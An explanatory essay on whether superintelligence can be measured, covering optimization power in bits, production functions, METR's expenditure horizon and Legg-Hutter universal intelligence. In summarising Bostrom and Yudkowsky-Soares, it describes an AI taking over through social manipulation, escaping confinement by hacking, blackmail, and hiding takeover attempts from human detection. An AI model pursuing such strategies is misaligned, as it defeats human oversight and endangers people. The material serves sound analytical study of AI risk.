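# Can superintelligence be precisely defined and measured, and would the measure predict what such a system can do?

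## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 1997 as an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in almost every field, a definition the online forum LessWrong repeats. Most writers who use the word have artificial systems in mind. The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to define intelligence precisely enough to measure it with a number. Other writers, and sometimes the same people, have described what a superintelligence could do, such as redesign itself, invent new technologies and outwit governments. It is far from obvious that such a number would help predict whether a system could do these things.

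A LessWrong commenter raised this difficulty under a post of 20 June 2012. The commenter granted that information theory lets one define intelligence as optimization power, roughly the ability to bring about outcomes that would otherwise be improbable. The commenter then asked what connects such a definition to the "supposed capabilities of super-intelligences" that the thread was arguing about.

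In the post *Help me make SI's arguments clear*, crazy88 (2012) wanted to set out the case of the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as a list of numbered premises. The premises were that superintelligent AI is highly likely within a century or so, that without research into making it safe it will probably threaten a global catastrophe, that such research has a reasonable chance of working, and that the research therefore deserves more money than it gets. One reader stopped at the first premise because it used the single word "superintelligent" for an idea that the reader thought needed pages of explanation.

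crazy88 replied with a definition from the philosopher David Chalmers, on which a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse, and added that the relevant quantity was optimization power, as opposed to some more general sense of intelligence. Neither half of the answer went down well. How would anyone measure a human and a mouse on one scale, *Help me make SI's arguments clear* has a commenter asking, without assuming from the start that humans are smarter? And optimization power, another objected, is itself "really vague", because it blurs the amount by which something narrows the range of possible futures with the amount by which it can control that narrowing. A landslide across a mountain road narrows the futures of everyone in the valley. So does a border guard who decides which cars to let through, but the guard can choose.

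Someone then proposed expressing the notion in economic terms, but nobody in the thread supplied a rule for converting optimization power into economic power. Such a rule would give a strong argument that human civilization could not control a machine trying to subvert the world's industry, because the machine would most likely have to become an economic power along the way.

Such complaints were common at the time. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute's arguments were too vague to allow a tight rebuttal. The complaints continued after Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence. A reader who had checked the book's index entries for "optimization power" and found no definition wrote the LessWrong post *What is optimization power, formally?* The closest the book came was an account based on rates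 of change and "recalcitrance" (how strongly a system resists improvement), which the reader thought merely replaced one vague term with others. A critic of the formal measure answered that optimization power is a good informal concept, better than "intelligence", as long as people don't take it too literally.

### A measure, a list of abilities, and the link between them

Some of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish a measure of intelligence, a list of claimed abilities, and a predictive link between them. A measure assigns a number to a system. A list of claimed abilities describes what the system could supposedly do in the world. A predictive link is an explicit rule for making a testable forecast of those abilities from the number.

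Chess has all of these. The Elo rating is the measure, beating a given opponent is the ability, and a formula links the two. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points. A rating lead of 200 means about 76% of the available points, and a lead of 400 means about 91%. A few hundred games are enough to test the forecast, though a chess rating gives forecasts only for chess and not for other games such as poker.

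In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455. That score is a measurement, but nobody knows what such a machine could do, because nothing links the score to its other abilities. The machine might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms that are superb at intelligence-test questions and at little else.

Part of the link between a measure and what a system can do is sometimes easy to find. Bostrom distinguishes intelligence that is superior in speed, in the number of minds working together, and in quality. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, applies these distinctions to the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it ten times faster, while ten people working in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. The guide gives no such estimate for quality, because it is unclear what multiplying the quality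 of a mind by ten would mean, or how search speed would vary with a score such as IQ.

Writing the abilities into the definition of intelligence guarantees a link between intelligence and power, but the definition then can't be used to forecast anything, because one has to see what somebody achieves before giving them a score. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes giving such a definition. Asked what intelligence was, Patel said it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, and the questioner asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel concedes that, on such a definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

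### Bits, programs and preferences

The proposed measures use a few mathematical ideas, most of which can be explained with the example of a key lost in a chest of eight drawers.

One bit of information halves a set of equally likely possibilities. If a key is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers, learning that it is in the left-hand four gives you one bit, and two more bits identify the drawer. In general, an event of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a one-in-eight event carries 3 bits, and 20 bits single out about one case in a million. The logarithm is convenient because it lets us add the bits of independent events instead of multiplying their probabilities.

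Entropy is the average uncertainty about a quantity, in bits. It is calculated by averaging log₂(1/*p*) over all the possibilities, weighting each by its probability *p*. If the key is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers, the entropy is 3 bits. If the key is in the top drawer half the time and otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other seven, the entropy falls to about 2.4 bits, because a searcher who knows this has less to find out.

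Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces your uncertainty about another, measured in bits. In the earlier example with equally likely drawers, a flatmate who always says correctly whether the key is on the left or the right cuts your entropy from 3 bits to 2, so the mutual information between the answer and the key's location is 1 bit. If the flatmate is right only three times in four, it drops to about 0.19 bits, and if the flatmate answers by tossing a coin, it is zero.

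All of this concerns probabilities, whereas Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single object. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on a chosen reference machine. A million-digit string that repeats "01" has a program under 200 bits long in an ordinary programming language. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no such short program, because fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Changing the reference machine shifts every complexity by at most a fixed amount, and no algorithm can compute the exact value for every object.

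The logarithm also gives a way to grade predictions. Suppose we pay forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to whatever then happened. Someone who thinks rain is 80% likely, and says so, earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. Announcing 100% earns 0.8, so the scheme rewards exaggeration. If we pay by the logarithm of the probability instead, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. The total is also the same whether we score "rainy and cold" as one question or two. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* describes the logarithm as the only rule with both properties. That page is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. They conclude that prediction has something close to an objective score.

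Steering, which here means planning and acting to get a result, can't be measured until somebody specifies what the system is trying to achieve. This requires a preference ordering, which is a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. In the website's example, Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite tastes. A pineapple pizza on the table is a failure by Alice's ranking and a success by Bob's, so one can't judge how competent either of them is from the pizza alone. Optimization power measures, in bits, how improbable a result at least as good as the actual one would have been if the system had not acted. Calculating it requires only a ranking and a set of probabilities.

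A utility function goes further and puts numbers on the outcomes to show how much better one is than another. If Alice gives pepperoni 10, plain cheese 8 and pineapple 0, a coin toss between pepperoni and pineapple is worth 5 to her on average, so she will take the cheese. If cheese were worth only 2, she would take the gamble, even though her ranking of the three pizzas would be the same. According to a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, as the book's website roughly summarizes it, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either does so inefficiently or behaves as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. Someone in the 2012 thread asked whether a superintelligence must have a utility function inside it, and the reply was that the function usefully describes behaviour whether or not it appears in the code.

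### The abilities that people attribute to superintelligence

Good, a British statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The first claimed ability follows from this definition, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. In a passage that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints, Good added that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good supported building such a machine, and opened the paper by stating that human survival depends on doing so early. Half a century later, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012)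 of MIRI described the same explosion as a chain of events leading fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

Bostrom broke the general claim into parts. The sixth chapter of the 2014 book, which *Superintelligence 8* summarizes for the same reading group, has six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world:

- Intelligence amplification: the system can raise its own intelligence.
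- Strategizing: it can reach distant goals and overcome opponents who try to stop it.
- Social manipulation: it can talk its way out of human control, win support, and get people to do what it wants.
- Hacking: it can steal computing hardware, money and infrastructure, and break out of confinement.
- Technology research: it can develop weapons, surveillance and space transport.
- Economic productivity: it can earn the money to pay for everything else.

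Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilization. A system need not start with every superpower, because one that was strong at AI research could use that skill to build itself the others. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* adds that, in Bostrom's picture, a system skilled at strategy would make sure never to attempt a takeover that humans might detect and stop.

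Bostrom's largest claim is that, in the long run, a patient, well-coordinated agent with no opponents could take over much of the accessible universe with abilities as modest as those humans already have. Bostrom estimates that this would provide at least 10^85 computational operations, enough to emulate 10^58 human lives.

Yudkowsky has made claims about both what a superintelligence could infer and what it could do. In a 2008 passage quoted in a reader's comment at Understanding AI, he wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He has also argued that a superintelligence could use biotechnology or nanotechnology to build its own self-sustaining infrastructure, faster than people expect and by methods they might not have thought of.

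Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book concentrates on a conflict between AI and humanity, which it covers in a chapter titled "We'd Lose". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), an AI could act in the physical world by paying, persuading or blackmailing people. The book's example is Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X, which asked its audience for money to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. An AI could also hack the systems that run critical infrastructure, and it could act more directly by taking over machinery and robots. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a system on the level of a moderately gifted human genius would beat humanity, since it could copy itself almost at once, think much faster and work without rest.

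They are confident that the machine would win such a conflict, though they do not say how, and do not know which strategy it would choose or what technologies it would invent. They compare it to Stockfish, a chess program that will beat any human player with moves that nobody can list beforehand. They call the outcome of the conflict an "easy call" and its details a "hard call".

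## Superintelligence as optimization power measured in bits

Yudkowsky published a formula for optimization power in 2008, years before readers on LessWrong complained that the term was vague. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10^29 atoms. Very few arrangements of those atoms would make a car, and most of those that would run are worse for a driver than the Corolla, perhaps because the air conditioner doesn't work. The designers therefore hit a tiny target in an enormous space of possible arrangements. Yudkowsky proposed measuring the power of a mind, or of a mindless process such as natural selection, by how small a target it can hit.

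### Counting the bits

A system's optimization power in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the system's own preferences, as the one it achieved.

Suppose a tenant ranks eight vacant flats and ends up in the second-best. Two of the eight flats are at least that good, a share of 1/4, so the result scores −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. The best flat would score 3 bits. The worst would score 0, because all eight flats are at least that good.

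Simple counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, and it doesn't work when outcomes vary continuously. Yudkowsky's fuller account, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), therefore allows for a reference distribution, meaning the probabilities of the outcomes if no optimizer were at work. The score of an outcome *x* is then

OP(*x*) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as *x*),

where P is the probability under the reference distribution. Suppose that a letting agency assigns flats to tenants who express no preference, and that it gives out each of the two best flats only one time in 64. The default chance of doing at least as well as the second-best flat is 1/32, so the same flat now scores 5 bits instead of 2.

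An action often has uncertain results. Matt MacDermott and co-authors, in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), score an action by averaging the bits over the outcomes it might produce:

OP(*a*) = Σ P(*x* given *a*) × OP(*x*).

With eight equally likely flats, getting the best one scores 3 bits, the second-best 2, and the worst 0. A bold application that wins the best flat half the time and the worst otherwise therefore averages 1.5 bits, less than the 2 bits for a cautious application that always secures the second-best.

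At its strongest, the proposal means that if you know a system's goal and how many bits of optimization it can exert, you can predict roughly how good a result it will get without predicting any of its steps. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. It was predictable in the same way as Stockfish. By contrast, nobody can predict where the balls on a billiards table will stop without following their whole paths.

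Yudkowsky requires that a claim about a system's preferences shorten the description of what happens. Without this requirement, anything could count as an optimizer, because we could choose its preferences afterwards. If we flip a coin 30 times and then say it "wanted" exactly that sequence, the coin scores 30 bits. But stating that preference takes as many bits as stating the sequence, so the description gets no shorter. Saying that Deep Blue "wants" to win takes only a few words and helps predict thousands of games.

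Yudkowsky also treats a high score as strong evidence that an optimizer is present. A commenter under the post pointed out that this inference depends on how optimizers usually score. If we knew that every optimizer in the area scored at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence that no optimizer was present, even though chance alone produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the score exactly for most real problems. No one has a list of every possible arrangement of a Corolla's 10^29 atoms, for example. He regards the formula as an ideal that practical methods approximate, as statisticians approximate perfect Bayesian reasoning.

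### Why resources had to count

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Patel has the same difficulty with Stalin. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now bring about many results that Einstein cannot, but nobody would call the idiot more intelligent. Conversely, a brilliant AI on a computer with no connection to anything it could affect exerts no optimization power.

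The following day, Yudkowsky answered by proposing that intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". The words "cross-domain" exclude narrow specialists. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job, while a person can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Narrowness can also be fatal in a conflict. A tiger can chase a person who runs and wait below one who climbs a tree, but a person can kill the tiger with poisoned meat because it can't plan for poison.

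The word "efficient" addresses Hanson's point. Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. The LessWrong rerun of *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* also records an alternative, which is to divide by the optimization that had already gone into making the system.

Without some correction of this kind, evolution would seem extremely intelligent. It produced the butterfly, which human engineers can't yet build, but it took about 3.85 billion years and, on Yudkowsky's figure, 10^44 experiments. Brute-force search would seem even more intelligent, since, as a commenter on *Optimization* observed, if you ignore the number of trials and the time taken, the most powerful algorithm is usually one that tries every possibility.

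Some readers thought the correction unnecessary. In the 2012 LessWrong thread *How to measure optimisation power*, one argued that the formula already accounts for resource use, since an AI that spent all its time calculating would never change anything and would score badly. That is true of a system with fixed resources and a deadline, but it does not help to compare two systems when one has a thousand times as much hardware as the other, which is the comparison Hanson was asking about.

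### Ten million identical bits

A commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Toby tried the measure on two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits, about the size of an MP3 file that plays for a little over a minute. One task requires that no two neighbouring bits differ, and the other requires that the bits make a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3.

Of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings, only two satisfy the rule about neighbours, all zeros and all ones. The share of successes is therefore 2/2^10,000,000, and the score is 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings are pleasant songs, so producing a song scores less. If 2^1,000,000 of the strings were pleasant songs, for example, producing one would score 9,000,000 bits. The measure wrongly ranks printing zeros as the harder task, though a beginner needs only a minute to write a program that prints ten million of them, and a program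 that composes good music is very hard to write.

Yudkowsky replied that producing the identical bits seems easy because a person spots the short program at once and does not notice the mental work of finding it. Someone who could only guess strings at random and ask a tester whether each was right would find the identical bits harder to produce than the song. One can also imagine a mind that sings MP3s without effort and struggles with repetition. On this view, the difficulty we feel is that of finding a program that searches the space well, and "impressiveness" is a more complicated notion that depends on facts about human minds. For example, Deep Blue's programmers made one big effort, after which the program still has to search afresh in every game.

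Another reader thought this reply relied on a very unhelpful tester. Suppose instead that the tester reports how many pairs of neighbours still differ. A program can go through the string from left to right, try flipping everything after each position, and keep the change whenever the count falls. It will finish in at most ten million trials, while blind guessing would take around 2^9,999,999. The bit score is the same in both cases.

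Another comment made the point by comparing two programs. One climbs a single smooth hill, and the other finds the highest peak in a mountain range. They get the same score if the summits are equally small fractions of the areas searched, even though the hill-climber would get stuck on the first foothill of the range. Yudkowsky accepted this description and said that he was measuring the size of the target and ignoring the shape of the space.

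That defence keeps the measure consistent but removes most of its forecasting power. A system that can exert 9,999,999 bits on one task may be unable to do another that requires a million fewer. Predicting whether it can requires knowing how the second problem is structured and what search methods the system has, and the score includes neither.

### Hanson's production function

Hanson also objected to simply dividing output by the resources used. Yudkowsky quotes him in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) as saying that this "makes little sense" even if output is measured in bits. Yudkowsky agreed that the method was naive and gave an example in which one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computer operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratio is the same, but solutions worth 80 bits are about a trillion times rarer than solutions worth 40, so the second mind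 is probably much better designed.

Hanson's alternative was a production function, which economists use to describe how a factory's output depends on inputs such as labour and machinery. For a mind, it would give the output on a particular task as a function of the inputs and the mind's features. One could then ask how much the output would rise with a little more memory or time. This gives a curve, or a surface when there are several inputs, whereas Yudkowsky's ratio gives a single number.

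Yudkowsky doubted that this would work for minds. Two copies of a computer file are worth about as much as one, so the output of mental work doesn't add up like tonnes of steel. Economists normally handle such problems with market prices, but prices can't be used to measure how smart a society is, because they depend on the judgement of its own members, such as its hedge funds. An AI's own valuation of its resources is also ambiguous. If it would give up two units of processing for one unit of memory, memory may be twice as valuable, or the AI may be bad at using its processors.

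Among other criteria, he wanted a definition that would let an observer recognize intelligence from outside and compare minds with different goals. He ended by conceding that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Some pairs would then have no ranking, such as when mind A does better with few resources and mind B does better with many.

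That case has since turned out to be common. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, compares AI agents and people by plotting score against spending, which is close to what Hanson proposed. If an agent's curve flattens early, one score at a reasonable budget describes the agent well. If the curve keeps rising, a single score depends on how much the tester spent. In that case, METR suggests reporting how fast the score grows with spending, for instance as an elasticity, the percentage gain in score from 1% more spending.

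METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) tries to measure "optimization ability" in this way. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the human achieves more on larger ones. METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or very roughly $2,500. It then had agents start from a March 2026 record that took about 86 seconds to train the model.

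The agents' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR re-tested the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) puts the total human effort on the contest at about $250,000 and notes that METR tested none of the newer models, such as Fable 5 and Opus 5.

METR gets a usable number by fixing one task, one starting point and one currency, all restrictions that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. The expenditure horizon also has no finite value once an agent beats people at every budget, as a superintelligence would on almost every task. For such agents METR recommends dividing the human cost of reaching a given score by the agent's cost. This ratio still works when the agent is always cheaper, but only for results that people could reach at some price.

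### Putting utilities into the formula

Later writers on LessWrong mostly set resources aside and worked on the measure in bits. Yudkowsky's formula uses only the ranking of outcomes, so its scores can contradict an agent's preferences when outcomes are uncertain. Alice gives pepperoni pizza a utility of 10, cheese 8 and pineapple 0. If each is equally likely by default, pepperoni scores log₂3, or 1.58 bits, cheese scores 0.58 and pineapple 0. A coin toss between pepperoni and pineapple therefore averages 0.79 bits, more than a guaranteed cheese pizza, although Alice would rather have the cheese.

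*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by weighting outcomes by utility. Yudkowsky's formula uses the share of default probability that lies on outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The revised formula uses those outcomes' share of default expected utility, with utility measured relative to the worst outcome. Pepperoni accounts for 10 of the 18 units of utility on Alice's menu, so it scores −log₂(10/18), or 0.85 bits.

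The problem is that the score depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome can never happen. If we add a poisoned pizza with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of arriving, the three real pizzas are worth 1,010, 1,008 and 1,000 measured from the new bottom, and pepperoni's score rises to 1.58 bits. The worse the added pizza, the closer the score gets to Yudkowsky's original figure, because the differences between the real pizzas become negligible. MacDermott and co-authors think instead that a bad enough addition would make the score as low as you like, but their formula doesn't give that result. The formula also fails on the example that motivated it. They wanted the second-best of three outcomes to score more when it is nearly as good as the best, but without an addition like the poisoned pizza it always scores zero, since the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total.

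John Wentworth took another approach in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), building partly on Alex Flint's 2020 account of optimization. Flint describes an optimizing system as one that moves from a wide range of starting states into a small set of target states, and still gets there if disturbed on the way. In his example of building a house, the timber can start in many different piles, and if someone moves it ten feet to the left, the builders still end up with a house. Flint's account needs no reference distribution, but by itself it doesn't give a number of bits.

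Wentworth treated a goal as a code. An efficient code gives short descriptions to likely events and long ones to unlikely events. He therefore made preferred outcomes the likely ones, using a probability distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. For Alice, the code then needs 0.32 bits to describe pepperoni, 2.32 for cheese and 10.32 for pineapple. In general, an outcome's description length is a constant minus its utility, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the expected length of the world's description in this code.

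The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't give us a measure. Replacing pineapple with pepperoni saves 10 bits, which is just the difference between their utilities. If we had written Alice's utilities as 100, 80 and 0, she would make the same choices, but the saving would be 100 bits. Wentworth himself noted that utilities can be rescaled this way. He offered the result as a step towards a theory of agents and didn't claim that it measured their power.

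A measure that Alex Altair proposed in 2012 has a related problem. It divides the rate at which expected utility rises by the size of the expected utility. Applied to a single choice, it gives Alice a score of (10 − 6)/6, or about 0.67, for moving from a random pizza to pepperoni. Adding 94 to all her utilities again changes none of her decisions, but it lowers the score to (104 − 100)/100, or 0.04.

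Altair later gave up on utilities and returned to rankings. He now defines optimization as the movement of a system's state up an ordering, and the amount of optimization between two states as the difference between their scores in bits. Suppose you have three coins and want heads. The default probability of at least one head is 7/8, and that of three heads is 1/8, so going from one head to three takes log₂7, or about 2.8 bits. Under this definition, balls rolling into craters can count as optimizers. Altair considers agents a special kind of optimizer that does need utilities, because they must choose between gambles.

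### What a measure with utilities would have to satisfy

In August 2023 a sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* asked whether any formula could do the job. MacDermott and co-authors wanted a measure that would do for utility what Claude Shannon's measure of information did for probability. They set out six formal requirements:

- Continuity: small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only small changes in the score.
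- Invariance under scaling: multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Invariance under translation: so does adding the same number to every utility.
- Zero for no gain: an action scores zero if expected utility is the same as it would have been by default.
- Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility has a higher score.
- Convex-linearity: choosing between two actions at random scores the weighted average of their scores.

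They also informally required the measure to be "interesting and not weird". It should help us see something we could not easily see from expected utility.

The six formal requirements turn out to leave almost no choice. By convex-linearity, the score of an action must be the average of some number attached to each possible outcome. These numbers behave like a utility function. Strict monotonicity means that they rank every gamble in the same order as the system's real utilities do, and von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that two utility functions which agree on all gambles can differ only in their scale and their zero point. The requirement of zero for no gain fixes the zero point at the default expected utility. So for any system that isn't indifferent between all outcomes, the score must have the form

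*k* × (expected utility with the action − expected utility by default),

where *k* is a positive number that sets the unit. The invariance requirements force *k* to shrink when someone writes the utilities in larger numbers. One could, for example, divide by the gap between Alice's favourite and least favourite pizzas. Pepperoni then scores 0.4, cheese 0.2 and pineapple −0.6.

This is expected utility with a different ruler, so it fails the informal requirement. The proof leaves open that some subtle choice of *k* would be more revealing, and MacDermott and co-authors treat the result as fairly strong evidence against the project, without claiming to have ended it. The earlier proposals each give up something on the formal list:

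| Requirement | Yudkowsky | Utility-weighted version | Wentworth's bits saved | Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Invariance under scaling | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Invariance under translation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zero for no gain | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strict monotonicity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Convex-linearity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A choice of pizza shows how Yudkowsky's measure fails. If Alice slowly came to like cheese as much as pepperoni, pepperoni's score would drop suddenly from 1.58 bits to 0.58 when the two tied. Choosing at random scores 0.72 bits on average, although it achieves nothing. These failures need not trouble someone who thinks, as Altair does, that optimization concerns only rankings, because most of the requirements mention utilities.

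The last column is a proposal by Scott Garrabrant, which drops convex-linearity. It defines disturbance as how far an action moves the probabilities away from the default, whether or not anyone likes the result. The score is the smallest disturbance that would have produced a result at least as good, so a system that causes a large disturbance for a small benefit gets credit only for what the benefit required. Disturbance is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to describe events from one distribution in a code suited to another. If a good outcome happens half the time by default and an action raises that to three-quarters, the score is about 0.21 bits. When an action makes things worse, the score is negative, and its size is the disturbance needed to get back to where things started.

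Dropping convex-linearity means that actions have scores but particular outcomes don't. Another awkward feature of the formula is that it gives an infinite score to any action that guarantees the best outcome, whether the default chance of that outcome was a half or one in a billion. This happens because the divergence runs from the default to the improved distribution. Running it the other way gives 1 bit and about 30 bits respectively, as Yudkowsky's formula does.

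### The reference distribution and the goal

All of these measures need a default to compare against, and the choice of default can affect the result more than anything the system does. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that brings about the world you rank highest and one that gets you a taco. Pressing either takes one movement of a finger, but if we count over all possible states of the world, the first press shows vastly more optimization power than the second.

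A more realistic reference distribution, or default, removes some of the oddity. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so it should score more bits in the desert. But the score still depends heavily on which default is chosen, as the buttons show. If the default is a world without the buttons, pressing the first one may be worth hundreds of bits. If the default is a toddler who hits one of the two at random, it is worth 1 bit. The commenter concluded that finding the right default is more or less the entire problem, because a default that makes hard things improbable must already encode which things are hard.

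Building such a default also requires imagining the situation without the system. Suppose a friend is driving you to the airport. To score the friend's driving, you might imagine, contrary to what you believe, that the car turned at random at every junction, and ask how likely it would be to arrive on time. You have to ignore the competent driver while keeping the rest of what you know, so you must already have decided which part of the scene is the optimizer.

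Another commenter worried that the score would fall to zero for an observer who knew everything, since nothing would surprise them. Altair answered that the score measures how surprising the result would be if there were no optimizer, and someone who knows there is one can still calculate that. The reply is sound, but it makes the score depend on a hypothetical that observers may fill in differently. They may also disagree about when to measure the result. An investor who doubles a fortune by March and loses it by June would have a high score in March and a low one in June.

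The system's goal also limits the score. A person who wants only to watch television at home reaches the top of their ranking every evening. A reader's comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a more extreme case, an AI whose only aim is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next toss. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a shell around a star that captures the star's energy, to power a permanent search for any sign that it was tricked and the coin still exists. The AI scores slightly less than 1 bit by Yudkowsky's formula, because the coin had about an even chance of not landing heads anyway, while the program that prints ten million zeros scores nearly ten million times as much.

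One could try to separate the AI's ability from its modest goal by asking how many bits of optimization power it would exert with other goals. That requires choosing which goals to test and how much weight to give each.

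## Superintelligence as a high score across all computable tasks

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed testing agents on every goal that a computer program can describe, with more weight given to simpler goals. They had collected dozens of informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and computer scientists, and found that most meant roughly "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula expresses each part of that phrase mathematically.

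### The formula, term by term

Every test is a game played in turns. The agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program, takes an action. The environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In the Two Coins Game, for example, the agent guesses how many heads two coins will show, and a correct guess earns a dollar. The best guess is one head if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes its guess. Nobody explains the rules, so the agent has to work out what earns rewards, as a rat does in a laboratory maze. Because the environment determines the rewards, a tester can set any goal by choosing the environment.

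The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

- μ is an environment. The sum Σ runs over all computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1. An environment may involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description on the reference machine.
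- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of description.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because intelligence tests already reward people for preferring simple explanations. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its fifth value is 58, and a person who gave that answer on a test would get no credit.

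Preferring the simple explanation works only on average. Suppose someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". You get the note only if you say yes. By the thirteenth note a sensible player will be saying yes every time, but the thirteenth yes gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who happens to say no at that point survives. The game lowers the sensible player's score only slightly, because describing the exception takes extra bits and the game therefore counts for less in the score.

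### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already defined the agent with the highest possible score and called it AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and starts by giving each one the weight 2^(−K). After each observation, it raises the weights of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the others. It then considers every possible plan, calculates the weighted average of its future reward over all the hypotheses, and takes the first step of the plan with the highest average. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher weighted average. It doesn't get the highest reward in every environment.

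No computer can calculate AIXI's choices or any agent's exact score. To confirm you had found the shortest description of an environment, you would have to run every shorter program and check whether any of them also described it. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can identify all of them, so the search might never end. Even if you knew all the complexities, averaging over every possible future would take far too long. Algorithms that approximate AIXI exist and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force ones need rapidly growing resources for each further gain.

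AIXI can't model itself or another agent like it, because it considers only computable hypotheses and is itself uncomputable. Genewein and colleagues point to a 2025 extension of the theory that allows for such agents.

Legg and Hutter defend an uncomputable definition of intelligence by comparing it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if no program can compress it significantly. Nobody can check that completely, so in practice people test for many known patterns. If we defined randomness as passing a particular list of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all.

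### What the score gets right

The definition avoids several of the problems with optimization power. The tester sets the goals, so an AI that cares only about one coin can still get a high score if it plays the games well. The tester doesn't have to imagine what would have happened without the agent. Wealth and other outside resources, such as Stalin's army, don't raise the score because the agent can't use them in the Two Coins Game.

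Legg and Hutter also leave out efficiency, which Yudkowsky had to add. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't make us call it more intelligent. However, learning from few observations does raise the score.

The score is also meant to favour no species. An IQ compares one person with other people, which makes little sense for a machine. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) recounts that in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs that did about as well as people on IQ tests.

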